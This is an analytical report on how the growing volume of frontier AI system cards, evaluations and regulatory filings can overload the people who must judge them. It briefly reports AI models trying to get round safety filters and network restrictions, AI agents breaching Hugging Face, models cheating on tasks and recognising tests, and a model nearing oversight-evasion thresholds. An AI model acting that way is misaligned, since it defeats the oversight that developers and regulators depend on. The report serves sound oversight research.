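# Safety metric proliferation and analyst overload in frontier AI safety reporting

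## Who reads the safety evidence and what they decide

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them test each new model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and keep monitoring it once people are using it. As the models have grown more capable, the tests and monitoring records have multiplied, a trend called "safety metric proliferation". This can lead to "analyst overload", in which the people who must make decisions based on the results receive more than they can take in. An analyst here is anyone who must interpret safety evidence, such as an engineer on call, a chief executive, an outside evaluator or a government official.

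### The evidence and the documents that carry it

An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Capability tests cover what it can do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes such tests from studies of people using a model. In an uplift study, for instance, participants attempt a task with and without the model, and the experimenters measure the difference it makes.

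Behavioural audits test for tendencies such as misleading users or cooperating with misuse. Safeguard tests measure whether a model's refusals and the filters around it withstand attempts to bypass them. In expert red-teaming, which is slow and expensive, specialists try to bypass these safeguards by hand or probe for dangerous help in their own field. Outside testing can take any of these forms, and the UK government's AI Security Institute does a good deal of it.

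Monitoring covers what a model does in actual use. It uses transcripts, which are full records of what a model wrote and did in one run, to produce alerts, which signal that an event may need human attention. An alert where nothing is wrong is a false positive, and a monitor's precision is the share of its alerts that identify a real problem.

A metric is a number computed from an evaluation or from monitoring. It becomes an indicator when someone reads it as a sign of risk or of how well a safeguard works. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, during internal use, monitors detected occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked. Reading that metric as a sign of low risk is an interpretation that depends on whether the monitors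 would have detected something worse.

A threshold is a level, ideally fixed beforehand, at which a result requires a stated response. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies. Nine had capability thresholds, though some of the policies have changed since. Most thresholds are described in words, but the developer Magic chose a number, 50% accuracy on a coding benchmark, as the trigger for a full programme of dangerous-capability tests. Microsoft chose qualitative levels because they are more flexible while understanding of AI risk is still immature.

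Metrics also differ in how they affect a release. A model must pass gate metrics before release, and a worse result on a guardrail metric can stop the release. Diagnostic metrics only guide repairs.

Analysts find this material in a few standard documents. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report periodically assesses the overall risk across all of a developer's models and safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced since July, when its AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

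### The readers and their decisions

Monitoring staff decide whether a particular piece of work can continue, and they have the least time to do so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule OpenAI adopted after the breach. Automated classifiers and investigators review the models' activity and are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. When the safety, security and research teams receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

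Senior leaders make the decisions about release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company said in August it was looking to revise the framework. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft the risk report and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, are told of the decision afterwards. They must approve it, however, when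 the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other developers' models already pose.

Outside evaluators decide what to tell everyone else. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November 2026 agreements that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine models and safeguards inside OpenAI. The agreements do not give these evaluators a veto over a release.

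Regulators mostly read what developers send them. METR quotes the main duties, which come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. The Code's signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and update it at least every six months for their most capable models. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices correspond to both sets of rules.

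After reading the safety evidence, a developer can simply release a model that falls below every threshold. It can also release a model with safeguards, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires before deployment for any model at the level it calls High. At the higher level, Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. A developer can also restrict access. Anthropic's filters on Opus 5 block many offensive cyber tasks for ordinary customers, but the company lifts some of those blocks for security professionals who apply and qualify. A developer can also delay release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Regulators can take action too, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November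 2026.

### From scores to a verdict: Claude Opus 5

Readers can trace the chemical and biological weapons determination for Claude Opus 5 from the tests to the protections. Anthropic's policy sets two capability thresholds for these weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, acquire and use known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

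Neither definition contains a number, and the wording of CB-2 was only two months old. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its version log for 26 May that it had revised the threshold to track the threat better. ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in companies' documents, describes the earlier focus as assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing in its entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. On its face, replacing a world-leading specialist is a harder standard to meet than assisting a team that already has experts.

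Anthropic then had to decide how thoroughly to test Opus 5. It ran automated tests on several snapshots of the model, including a version without safeguards, and used the highest score on each test. It left out expert red-teaming, uplift trials and other tests that need human participants, and did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. It reasoned that Opus 5 did not exceed the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time. This is a sensible way to save scarce experts' time, but the reasoning is partly circular because the testing also had to establish how Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5.

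Opus 5 reached the level that Anthropic had marked as notable on two of the three tests relevant to CB-1. On one of those two, it scored 0.802 against a mark of 0.80. It also reached the notable level on both tests relevant to CB-2, although it cleared only the lower of two marks on the test with a human comparison group. Overall, it did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better in places.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although the scores did not establish whether it does. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It based the decision on Opus 5 being broadly more capable than earlier models, such as Sonnet 4.6, which it had already put in that category as a precaution.

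Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depended on evidence from outside the test suite. It had given Mythos 5 and an early snapshot of Opus 5 the same open-ended biological design project, to plan and finish alone in 24 hours. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. In one of its two attempts, the Opus 5 snapshot dropped part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours. Both times it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model for long, loosely defined research and did not cross CB-2.

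The experiment consisted of only three runs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated it at scale. The threshold also describes a skilled team using the model, whereas in the experiment the model worked alone. A competent scientist might have interrupted it and set it back to work. Anthropic's conclusion is still plausible, because its staff had seen the same habit in other tasks, and short tests with checkable answers reward the kind of work Opus 5 does well. However, the conclusion rests on expert opinion about a small number of cases.

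Anthropic judged the model to be "CB-1 but not CB-2" and applied the protections it calls ASL-3, at the level it already used for Opus 4.8. They include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who can get an exemption, payments to outsiders who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. If it had judged the model to be CB-2, its policy would have called for protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses, along with work to help policymakers detect and respond to specific threats. The two verdicts therefore differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Anthropic also says that whether a model has exactly crossed a threshold matters less once the protections for that threshold are in place.

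Safety decisions depend more on judgement as tests become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer separate them or rule out danger. Anthropic's older test suite for automated AI research is largely saturated, with Opus 5 scoring above the top human marks on all but two tasks, so Anthropic now relies chiefly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast the company's research is moving. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out the same kind of threshold for an earlier model required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

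### Overload, and three problems that resemble it

Information overload occurs when a reader has more material to interpret than they can process in the time available, and their judgement suffers as a result. A reader who can judge *r* items an hour and has *T* hours is overloaded when the number of items, *A*, exceeds *r* × *T*. If an alert takes ten minutes to assess, one person can assess three within OpenAI's half-hour limit, so even four arriving at once are too many. The same person could assess two dozen in a free afternoon.

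The inequality is a simplification. Items vary in difficulty, and a reader who skips the unimportant half and still decides well is busy rather than overloaded. But it shows what remedies can change. Aggregation, which combines several results into one score, grade or verdict, reduces the amount, as does triage, which means deciding which alerts or findings people examine first, later or not at all. A longer deadline adds time. Staffing matters because capacity depends on how many readers there are and what they know. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

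Three other problems can produce the same bad decision, and relieving the reader's load cures none of them.

Readers may lack evidence because a developer did not collect it or did not publish it. The Opus 5 system card has no uplift trial results because Anthropic did not run a trial. Anthropic also publishes only part of its internal data on how much AI speeds up its own research, citing competition. Outside evaluators face limits on what they can publish too. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research works inside OpenAI. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may explain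 how such limits affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Poor evidence is harder to spot because there may be plenty of it. CSET points out that many safety metrics are proxies. No one carries out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so evaluators measure things like the accuracy of an answer or the time a plan takes. A benchmark's questions may also have been in the model's training data. Studies with human participants have problems too. CSET cites one on planning biological attacks in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. An analyst with unlimited time could read every such result and still not know how dangerous the model is. Poor evidence can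 also cause overload when a developer responds to doubts about one weak test by adding several more.

Finally, decision-makers may understand the evidence but be unwilling to act on it. California accuses OpenAI of something similar in a lawsuit. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Those are allegations, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against them. A developer can also openly proceed despite the evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic can use its risk reports to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Anthropic says it no longer makes its safeguards independent of what rivals do because, if careful developers stopped alone,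 those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

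## How much there is to read, and in how much time

Whether a reader is overloaded depends on how much they have to read and how much time they have. Word count gives the best estimate of reading time. Pages are easier to count, but their number varies with charts and layout. The number of separate evaluations shows how many results a reader has to judge, and judging a result usually takes longer than reading about it.

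### How long the documents are

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a post in the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) wanted to fit the most useful facts about each new model onto something the size of a trading card. The 22 model and system cards they collected total about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average.

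A total of 476,000 words across 22 documents is about 21,600 words per document, which does not seem to fit the average of 30,700. The average probably covers only system cards, while the total also includes model cards, which tend to be shorter. At 30,700 words each, only 15 system cards would fit in 476,000 words, so at least seven of the 22 documents must be something else. If 12 were system cards, the other ten would average about 10,800 words.

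A short model card may be only a small part of what there is to read. Google DeepMind summarises its evaluations in model cards and publishes the full results in separate safety reports. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon has 14 pages and the safety report has 217, so counting only the card would leave out 94% of the pages.

| Document | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card | May 2025 | 123 |
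| Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card | September 2025 | 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 system card | 16 April 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 system card | 28 May 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | 9 June 2026 | 317 |
| Claude Opus 5 system card | 24 July 2026 | 194 |
| Gemini 4 Argon model card | Updated 13 October 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon safety report | 2026 | 217 |

The page counts for Claude 4, Fable 5 and Opus 5 are the last page numbers in the documents, and the others are reported lengths. Published counts often differ slightly because developers revise their cards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the Fable 5 card at 319 pages, but the copy Anthropic revised on 25 June has 317.

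Anthropic's cards grew quickly until the summer of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog in May 2025 that the Claude 4 card was nearly three times as long as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, which must therefore have had a little over 40 pages. The Fable 5 card is more than seven times as long as the 3.7 Sonnet card. The Opus 5 card, published six weeks after the Fable 5 card, is much shorter.

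### What the extra pages contain

The contents lists show how the pages are divided among sections. The last column of the table below counts the separate evaluations in the Opus 5 card. It includes each lowest-level heading under which Anthropic reports a test, review or interview, and leaves out introductions, methods, discussions and appendices.

| Subject | Claude 4 pages | Fable 5 pages | Opus 5 pages | Opus 5 evaluations |
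|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, including cyber | 37 | 54 | 39 | 17 |
| Harmful requests and misuse of agents | 11 | 29 | 27 | 16 |
| Alignment, including cheating on tasks | 43 | 119 | 41 | 20 |
| Model welfare | 22 | 34 | 29 | 9 |
| General capabilities | 0 | 56 | 43 | 38 |
| Introduction, summary and appendices | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 123 | 317 | 194 | 100 |

The Opus 5 card is 71 pages longer than the Claude 4 card, but 43 of those pages cover general capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and office work. The material on catastrophic risks grew by only two pages, and the material on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, shrank by two. A reader who wants only the safety evidence therefore has less extra to read than the total suggests, but cannot safely skip the capability results. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities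 partly because it was broadly more capable than earlier models.

The Fable 5 card has 119 pages on alignment, nearly three times as many as the Opus 5 card. Anthropic used much of that space to examine whether its other results could be trusted. For example, it measured how often the model recognised that it was being tested, how the model's behaviour changed when researchers suppressed that recognition, and how far a monitor could rely on the model's written reasoning. These tests lengthen the card, but without them readers would be less able to judge the rest of it.

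The total of 100 evaluations is a rough guide to the number of results. One heading covers four versions of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and another covers all the automated tests relevant to CB-1, while several alignment headings report different findings from the same automated audit. Sixty-two of the 100 fall outside the general capabilities chapter, which is still a large number of results to weigh against one another.

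### Turning pages into hours

The reading times in this section assume 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult reading non-fiction silently. At that speed, reading the average system card in the Free Systems collection once would take just over two hours, and reading all 476,000 words would take 33 hours.

The text of the Opus 5 card has about 342,000 characters. At six characters a word, including the space, that is 57,000 words, or four hours of reading. The same calculation gives just under three hours for the Claude 4 card and nearly seven for the Fable 5 card. These figures are approximate because the text includes contents lists, page numbers and chart labels.

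Someone whose job was to follow Anthropic could easily keep up with its system cards. Anthropic published the card for Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. Excluding Sonnet 5, the cards total 987 pages. At about 300 words a page, they would take 21 hours to read, spread over 14 weeks.

Following several developers is harder because their releases cluster. Campsie and colleagues describe a week in September when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. Four system cards of average length would take about eight and a half hours to read. Developers also make many smaller releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists seven cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, although some were for image or audio models that pose different risks.

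To judge a result after reading it, an analyst also needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, what a person would score, whether the test is saturated, and what result would have changed the decision. If that takes 15 minutes per evaluation, the 62 evaluations outside the capabilities chapter of the Opus 5 card require 15 and a half hours, and all 100 require 25. The 15 minutes is an assumption, but allowing even a modest amount of time to judge each result makes the work several times longer than the reading alone.

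If four such cards came out in one week, each with 62 safety evaluations, judging the evaluations would take 62 hours, not counting reading time. One analyst working 40 hours a week could not finish within the week, but a team of three could, as could one analyst with a month to do it. Overload therefore depends heavily on the number of analysts and the deadline.

Anthropic publishes a system card alongside each new model, so the public has no time to review it before customers start using the model. Independent readers can still influence later decisions or persuade the company to change something. Outside evaluators whom a developer invites in earlier have more opportunity to affect the release decision, even when they have no veto.

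### Following references and corrections

A system card may also depend on other documents. To check Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2, a reader needs the results for Mythos 5, because Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was the weaker model. The two cards total 511 pages and would take nearly 11 hours to read in full. Anthropic also refers readers to its most recent risk report for the reasons it considers the remaining chemical and biological risk low but not negligible.

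The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also refers readers to another document. In the card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The fuller discussion is in the August 2026 risk report. This avoids repetition and helps readers who already know the background, but anyone who starts with the latest card has to go back and find the report.

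Some readers have to return to a document they have finished because it has been corrected. The original executive summary of the Fable 5 card described alignment risk as "low", while the detailed assessment called it "very low". Until Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after release, people who read only the summary got a different verdict from people who read the detailed assessment. The error overstated the risk relative to Anthropic's actual view, so it probably did little harm, but an error that understated the risk could have been more serious.

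A correction can also appear in another document before it reaches the original. On 5 August 2025, in an addendum for the later model Opus 4.1, Anthropic published corrected numbers for a test that gave Claude 4 models impossible coding tasks. It did not correct the Claude 4 card itself until 2 September, so for four weeks even a careful reader of the card could have relied on a wrong result. A changelog helps because returning readers can check a few lines instead of the whole document.

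### What decision-makers receive

The public card only approximates what a developer's leaders read. For Claude 4, Anthropic compiled the scores from every snapshot it tested (versions of the model saved at different points in training) into a capabilities report for the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A separate team reviewed and criticised the findings. The public card mostly gives results for the final model.

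The number of scores is roughly the number of evaluations multiplied by the number of snapshots and the number of settings. For Opus 4, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots with safety training, multiple snapshots without it, and the final candidate. It generally repeated the tests on each one, both with and without extended reasoning. Even if "multiple" means only two, that is five snapshots and two settings, or ten scores per test.

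Anthropic found that some model snapshots did better on biological and chemical tests while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests, and it included the scores from all of them as a precaution. A leader who reads the capabilities report therefore has to compare results across snapshots as well as tests, and someone has to decide which differences matter. The developer's monitoring also produces alerts and transcripts.

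### Reports for governments

Regulators receive further documents. A developer with one model that needs six-monthly updates under the EU's Code of Practice would send the EU at least two updates a year. It would also send California four summaries under SB 53's default quarterly schedule. Anthropic's own policy adds two to four risk reports. The total is eight to ten periodic documents a year, not counting those that accompany new models.

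Much of the evidence in the eight to ten reports is the same, so the company does not have to write each one from scratch. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to set out how it meets both sets of rules. Reuse saves the company time, but a regulator still has to work out what has changed since the last version and whether the same words mean the same thing under a different law.

The work also increases with the number of developers. If 12 companies each sent California four summaries a year, its Office of Emergency Services would receive 48, or nearly one a week. Spending two hours on each would take 96 hours a year, which one qualified person could manage. Spending 25 hours checking the evaluations behind each summary would take 1,200 hours, a large part of a full-time job.

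How many staff a regulator needs depends on what it intends to do with the reports. A few people can file summaries and look for obvious problems, but independent checking requires more staff, with expertise in subjects as different as virology and computer security. The California office is an emergency-management agency whose staff mostly deal with wildfires and earthquakes, so they may need specialist help. The EU's AI Office works mainly on AI regulation, but it receives reports on many models.

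### The case for long reports

Some close readers prefer long reports. Mowshowitz, who has written book-length analyses of system cards, welcomed Google's decision to publish 217 pages on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon alongside the 14-page card. The card summarised the red-teaming by stating that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That statement does not show how difficult the tests were or how close the model came to failing, so an outsider needs the longer report to check it.

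Google's safety report contained information that would matter to a regulator. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's thresholds for assisting cyberattacks, providing dangerous biological information and evading human oversight. Google also described the safeguards and monitoring it had added in response. A short document can include these conclusions but has little room for the evidence behind them.

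Despite the report's length, Mowshowitz found it frustrating because it often concentrated on the wrong details and gave scores without enough context to interpret them. Google also compared Argon with different earlier models from test to test, in ways he thought favoured Argon. Explaining each score more fully would have helped him, even though it would have lengthened the report. Removing the results that nobody could interpret might also have helped.

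Also, not everyone needs to read every page of a long report. In his review of the Fable 5 card, Mowshowitz skipped material that had changed little since earlier cards. An executive can read the conclusions, a biologist can examine the biological tests, and a journalist can use Mowshowitz's analysis to find the important passages. Campsie and colleagues admire that analysis but see the need for it as a sign of how difficult the original reports have become. Both views are reasonable. A specialist's guide reduces the load on other readers, but they then depend on the specialist's judgement and on someone continuing to write the guide.

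The length of a document shows how much there is to read, but not whether readers are overloaded. Each reader might need only ten pages of a well-organised thousand-page report, while a ten-page report could be so vague that a regulator would spend weeks asking for the missing details. Evidence of overload would have to come from readers' decisions, for instance if they missed an important finding that they would have noticed in a smaller set of results.

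Scrutiny may also become harder even if reports stay the same length. If AI development accelerates, outsiders may have less time between the publication of a card and the harm it should have helped them foresee. Developers may also cite private evidence more often, to protect trade secrets or for security. As the risks and the commercial stakes grow, they will have stronger reasons to make the evidence look reassuring. Penalising developers for long or imperfect cards could make scrutiny harder still by encouraging them to publish less.

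AI systems could also make scrutiny easier by repeating experiments and examining far more transcripts than people can, and developers could give outside reviewers access to their best internal models for this work. Reviewers could send each section to the relevant test's designers, who would notice misuse more quickly. Anthropic's releases between April and July 2026 do not yet show review time shrinking steadily, although the shortest gap came just before the longest card.

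## What too much information does to judgement

Extra information can lead a reader to miss an important finding, give it too little weight because irrelevant ones surround it, grow more confident without becoming more accurate, rely too much on whatever came first, or put off deciding. Some of these effects appear in experiments with only a few facts, so a shorter report would not prevent all of them.

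### Missed findings

Researchers usually draw information overload as an upside-down U. As people receive more information, their decisions improve up to a point and then get worse. Past that point, they stop using the extra information in the decision and find it harder to set priorities or recall what they read earlier. The curve goes back to Schroder, Driver and Streufert's *Human Information Processing* (1967). They also argued that a fairly heavy load makes people process more, until it becomes too heavy. The reader's rate *r* in the inequality *A* > *r* × *T* would then rise with the number of items *A*, but only up to a point.

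Eppler and Mengis surveyed 97 articles from marketing, accounting, information systems and organisation science in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (2003), and published the survey again as *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004). They describe the curve as controversial but finally confirmed. I would treat that conclusion with some caution because they chose articles in which overload was a main subject, and researchers who gave people more information and saw no harm might not have used the term.

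The curve in Eppler and Mengis is also only a sketch, with no numbers on either axis, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether 62 safety evaluations are too many. The position of the peak probably depends on the material, since some of the researchers they cite count novelty, ambiguity and complexity as part of the load, and system cards are high in all three. Others measure overload by asking people whether they feel stressed or confused, but a reviewer's feelings don't reliably show whether they decided well or missed the most important page.

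In a model review, a reviewer might miss one transcript, deep in a chapter on alignment, that contradicts the chapter's conclusion. Two reviewers can estimate how many important findings they have both missed if each reads the evidence alone and lists the findings that matter. Suppose one lists 12, the other lists 10, and six appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and the same formula gives 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 findings in total. The two lists contain 16 different findings, so about four probably appear on neither list. The real number is likely to be higher, because the formula assumes that the reviewers notice findings independently, and both will tend to notice the conspicuous ones.

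A review team can also plant a finding of known importance in a practice version of the evidence and count how many reviewers report it. This tests attention directly, though reviewers who expect a planted finding may read more carefully than usual. A test of monitoring staff would also have to account for alarm fatigue, in which people who have seen many false alarms stop responding to alarms.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

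Slovic (1973), in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to investment researchers, described an experiment on horse-race handicappers that was still in progress. The blogger Big Al (2020) reproduces the passage in *Study of Horse Handicappers*. Slovic and his colleagues asked eight expert handicappers to choose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they would most want from a list of 88 on horses' past-performance charts. The handicappers predicted the top five finishers in 40 past races, with the names removed, at each of the four levels of information, and stated how confident they were.

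On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five variables as with 40. Three became less accurate as the information increased, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. They also became less consistent. With more variables, they changed their rankings more when they judged a race a second time.

The experiment is useful here because the participants were experts, they chose their own information, and the races had known results. But eight people are too few to show whether extra information harmed some handicappers and helped others, or whether those differences were chance. Each handicapper also started with the five variables he thought most useful, so the later ones were less useful in his opinion. A reviewer who receives 100 evaluations in no particular order does not have that advantage.

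Stuart Oskamp had found a similar pattern in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). He gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, the case history of a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their accuracy barely moved, from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last, when guessing would have scored 20%. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. However, everyone read the same case, and it may have been unusually hard to predict. In *A Little Learning* (1978), Fischhoff and Slovic reported eight more experiments on overconfidence when people combine several cues, which makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to one patient or eight gamblers.

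Reading several tests that share a weakness might make a reviewer more confident without adding much evidence. Suppose five multiple-choice biology tests all suggest that a model falls short of a threshold. If none of them measures practical laboratory skill, the last four add little, but the reviewer may feel much surer after reading them. To detect this, reviewers can write down the probability that the model is below the threshold after reading the main results and again after reading the full report, then name the evidence that accounts for any change.

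Checking whether the probabilities were accurate is harder, because nobody may ever learn whether a model crossed a threshold. Reviewers can practise on questions that will be answered, such as whether outside testers will find a way round a safeguard within a month. A common scoring rule takes the probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. If the testers fail, a reviewer who gave them a 90% chance of success scores 0.81, and one who gave them 70% scores 0.49. Over many forecasts, the rule penalises confidence that the evidence did not support.

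Slovic's test of consistency is even easier to copy. A reviewer can judge the same evidence again some weeks later, with the model's name removed. A large change in the verdict would suggest that the reviewer weighs the results differently each time, which a fixed scoring rule would prevent.

### Irrelevant facts that weaken relevant ones

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley found in *The Dilution Effect* (1981) that irrelevant information can weaken the influence of relevant information on people's predictions. People predicted poor grades for a student who studied three hours a week and good grades for one who studied 31. When the description also included irrelevant facts, such as the number of plants the student kept, their predictions moved towards the average, sometimes dramatically.

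Probability theory shows why this is a mistake. A finding's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the finding would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. Reviewers should multiply the odds they started with by the ratio for each independent finding:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is dangerous, then sees a result nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The probability of danger rises to 90%. An irrelevant result is equally likely either way, so it leaves the probability at 90%. A weakly worrying result, 1.5 times as likely from a dangerous model, should raise it to about 93%. But a reviewer who averages the probabilities that the two worrying results would each give alone, 90% and 60%, lowers the estimate to 75%.

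Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, tested whether irrelevant facts dilute people's judgements less when they expect to justify them. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict one man's grades and to estimate how likely another man was to be a child abuser. Some students received only relevant facts, while others also received facts that a separate group had rated as useless for the prediction. Half believed their answers were confidential, and the other half expected a recorded interview about how they had used the information.

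The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and the midpoint that Tetlock and Boettger told them to choose if they had no useful information. The grade scale ran to 4.0, with a midpoint of 3.0, and the abuse scale ran from 1 to 11, with a midpoint of 6.

| Prediction and group | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, confidential | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
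| Grades, expecting an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Abuse, confidential | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Abuse, expecting an interview | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Expecting an interview roughly doubled the dilution. It also led students to make more extreme predictions when the extra facts supported a conclusion, so it did not simply make them cautious. They seem to have tried harder to use everything. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable, and therefore a poor scholar. On the grades question, students who expected an interview made predictions almost as close to the midpoint with irrelevant facts (0.11 away) as with facts that pointed the other way (0.08 away).

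The experiment was small for its complexity, with ten students in each of 16 conditions. Judging by the numbers, the same 160 students answered both questions, so the second result is not a separate replication. The effect of accountability was statistically significant both times, but not by a wide margin. The basic dilution effect is better supported because other researchers had already found it.

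Researchers disagree about the cause of the dilution effect. *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, by Peters and Rothbart, argues from two experiments that irrelevant facts change how well a person fits a category. A detail that fits the popular image of a lazy student could then strengthen the prediction of bad grades. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the idea that people combine evidence badly. It used simple visual stimuli and asked participants for likelihood ratios, so that the researchers could check each judgement separately. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, which reports an experiment on product descriptions, attributes part of the effect to ordinary conversation. People expect others to tell them only what is relevant, so they look for relevance in whatever they are told.

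The conversational explanation fits system cards well. A developer may include a result for completeness or because an earlier card had it, but a reader may reasonably assume it was included because it matters. An alarming score on a biology test could then influence readers less because a dozen saturated tests surround it. If this explanation is right, telling readers which results are irrelevant to the verdict should help.

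Reviewers can test for dilution by recording a verdict on the few most informative results before they read the rest. If their verdict then moves towards the middle, they should be able to name a later result that justifies the move. With enough reviewers, a developer could give half of them the full evidence and the other half a version without the uninformative tests. A milder average verdict from those who saw the full evidence would point to dilution.

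### First impressions and postponed decisions

A primacy effect occurs when early evidence has more influence than it deserves because people interpret later evidence to fit it. In a model review, the developer's executive summary usually comes first. A reviewer who has just read that a model's risk is "low" may treat a worrying transcript in chapter six as an exception, when reading the transcript first might have led them to question the verdict. The mistaken summary of the Fable 5 card shows that a summary can conflict with the evidence in the report, although nobody has published evidence of how many readers it misled.

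The simplest test is for the organisers to have half the reviewers read the developer's summary first and half read it last, then compare their verdicts. A reviewer working alone can write a short summary of the evidence before reading the developer's, then compare the two.

According to Tetlock and Boettger, Tetlock had earlier found that people who expected to justify a judgement in a legal case remembered the evidence better and showed no primacy effect. He and Kim also found that accountability made people's confidence more realistic. A developer that requires its reviewers to defend their verdicts to the board might therefore reduce primacy effects and overconfidence but worsen dilution. This requirement makes most sense if someone removes the irrelevant material before the reviewers see it.

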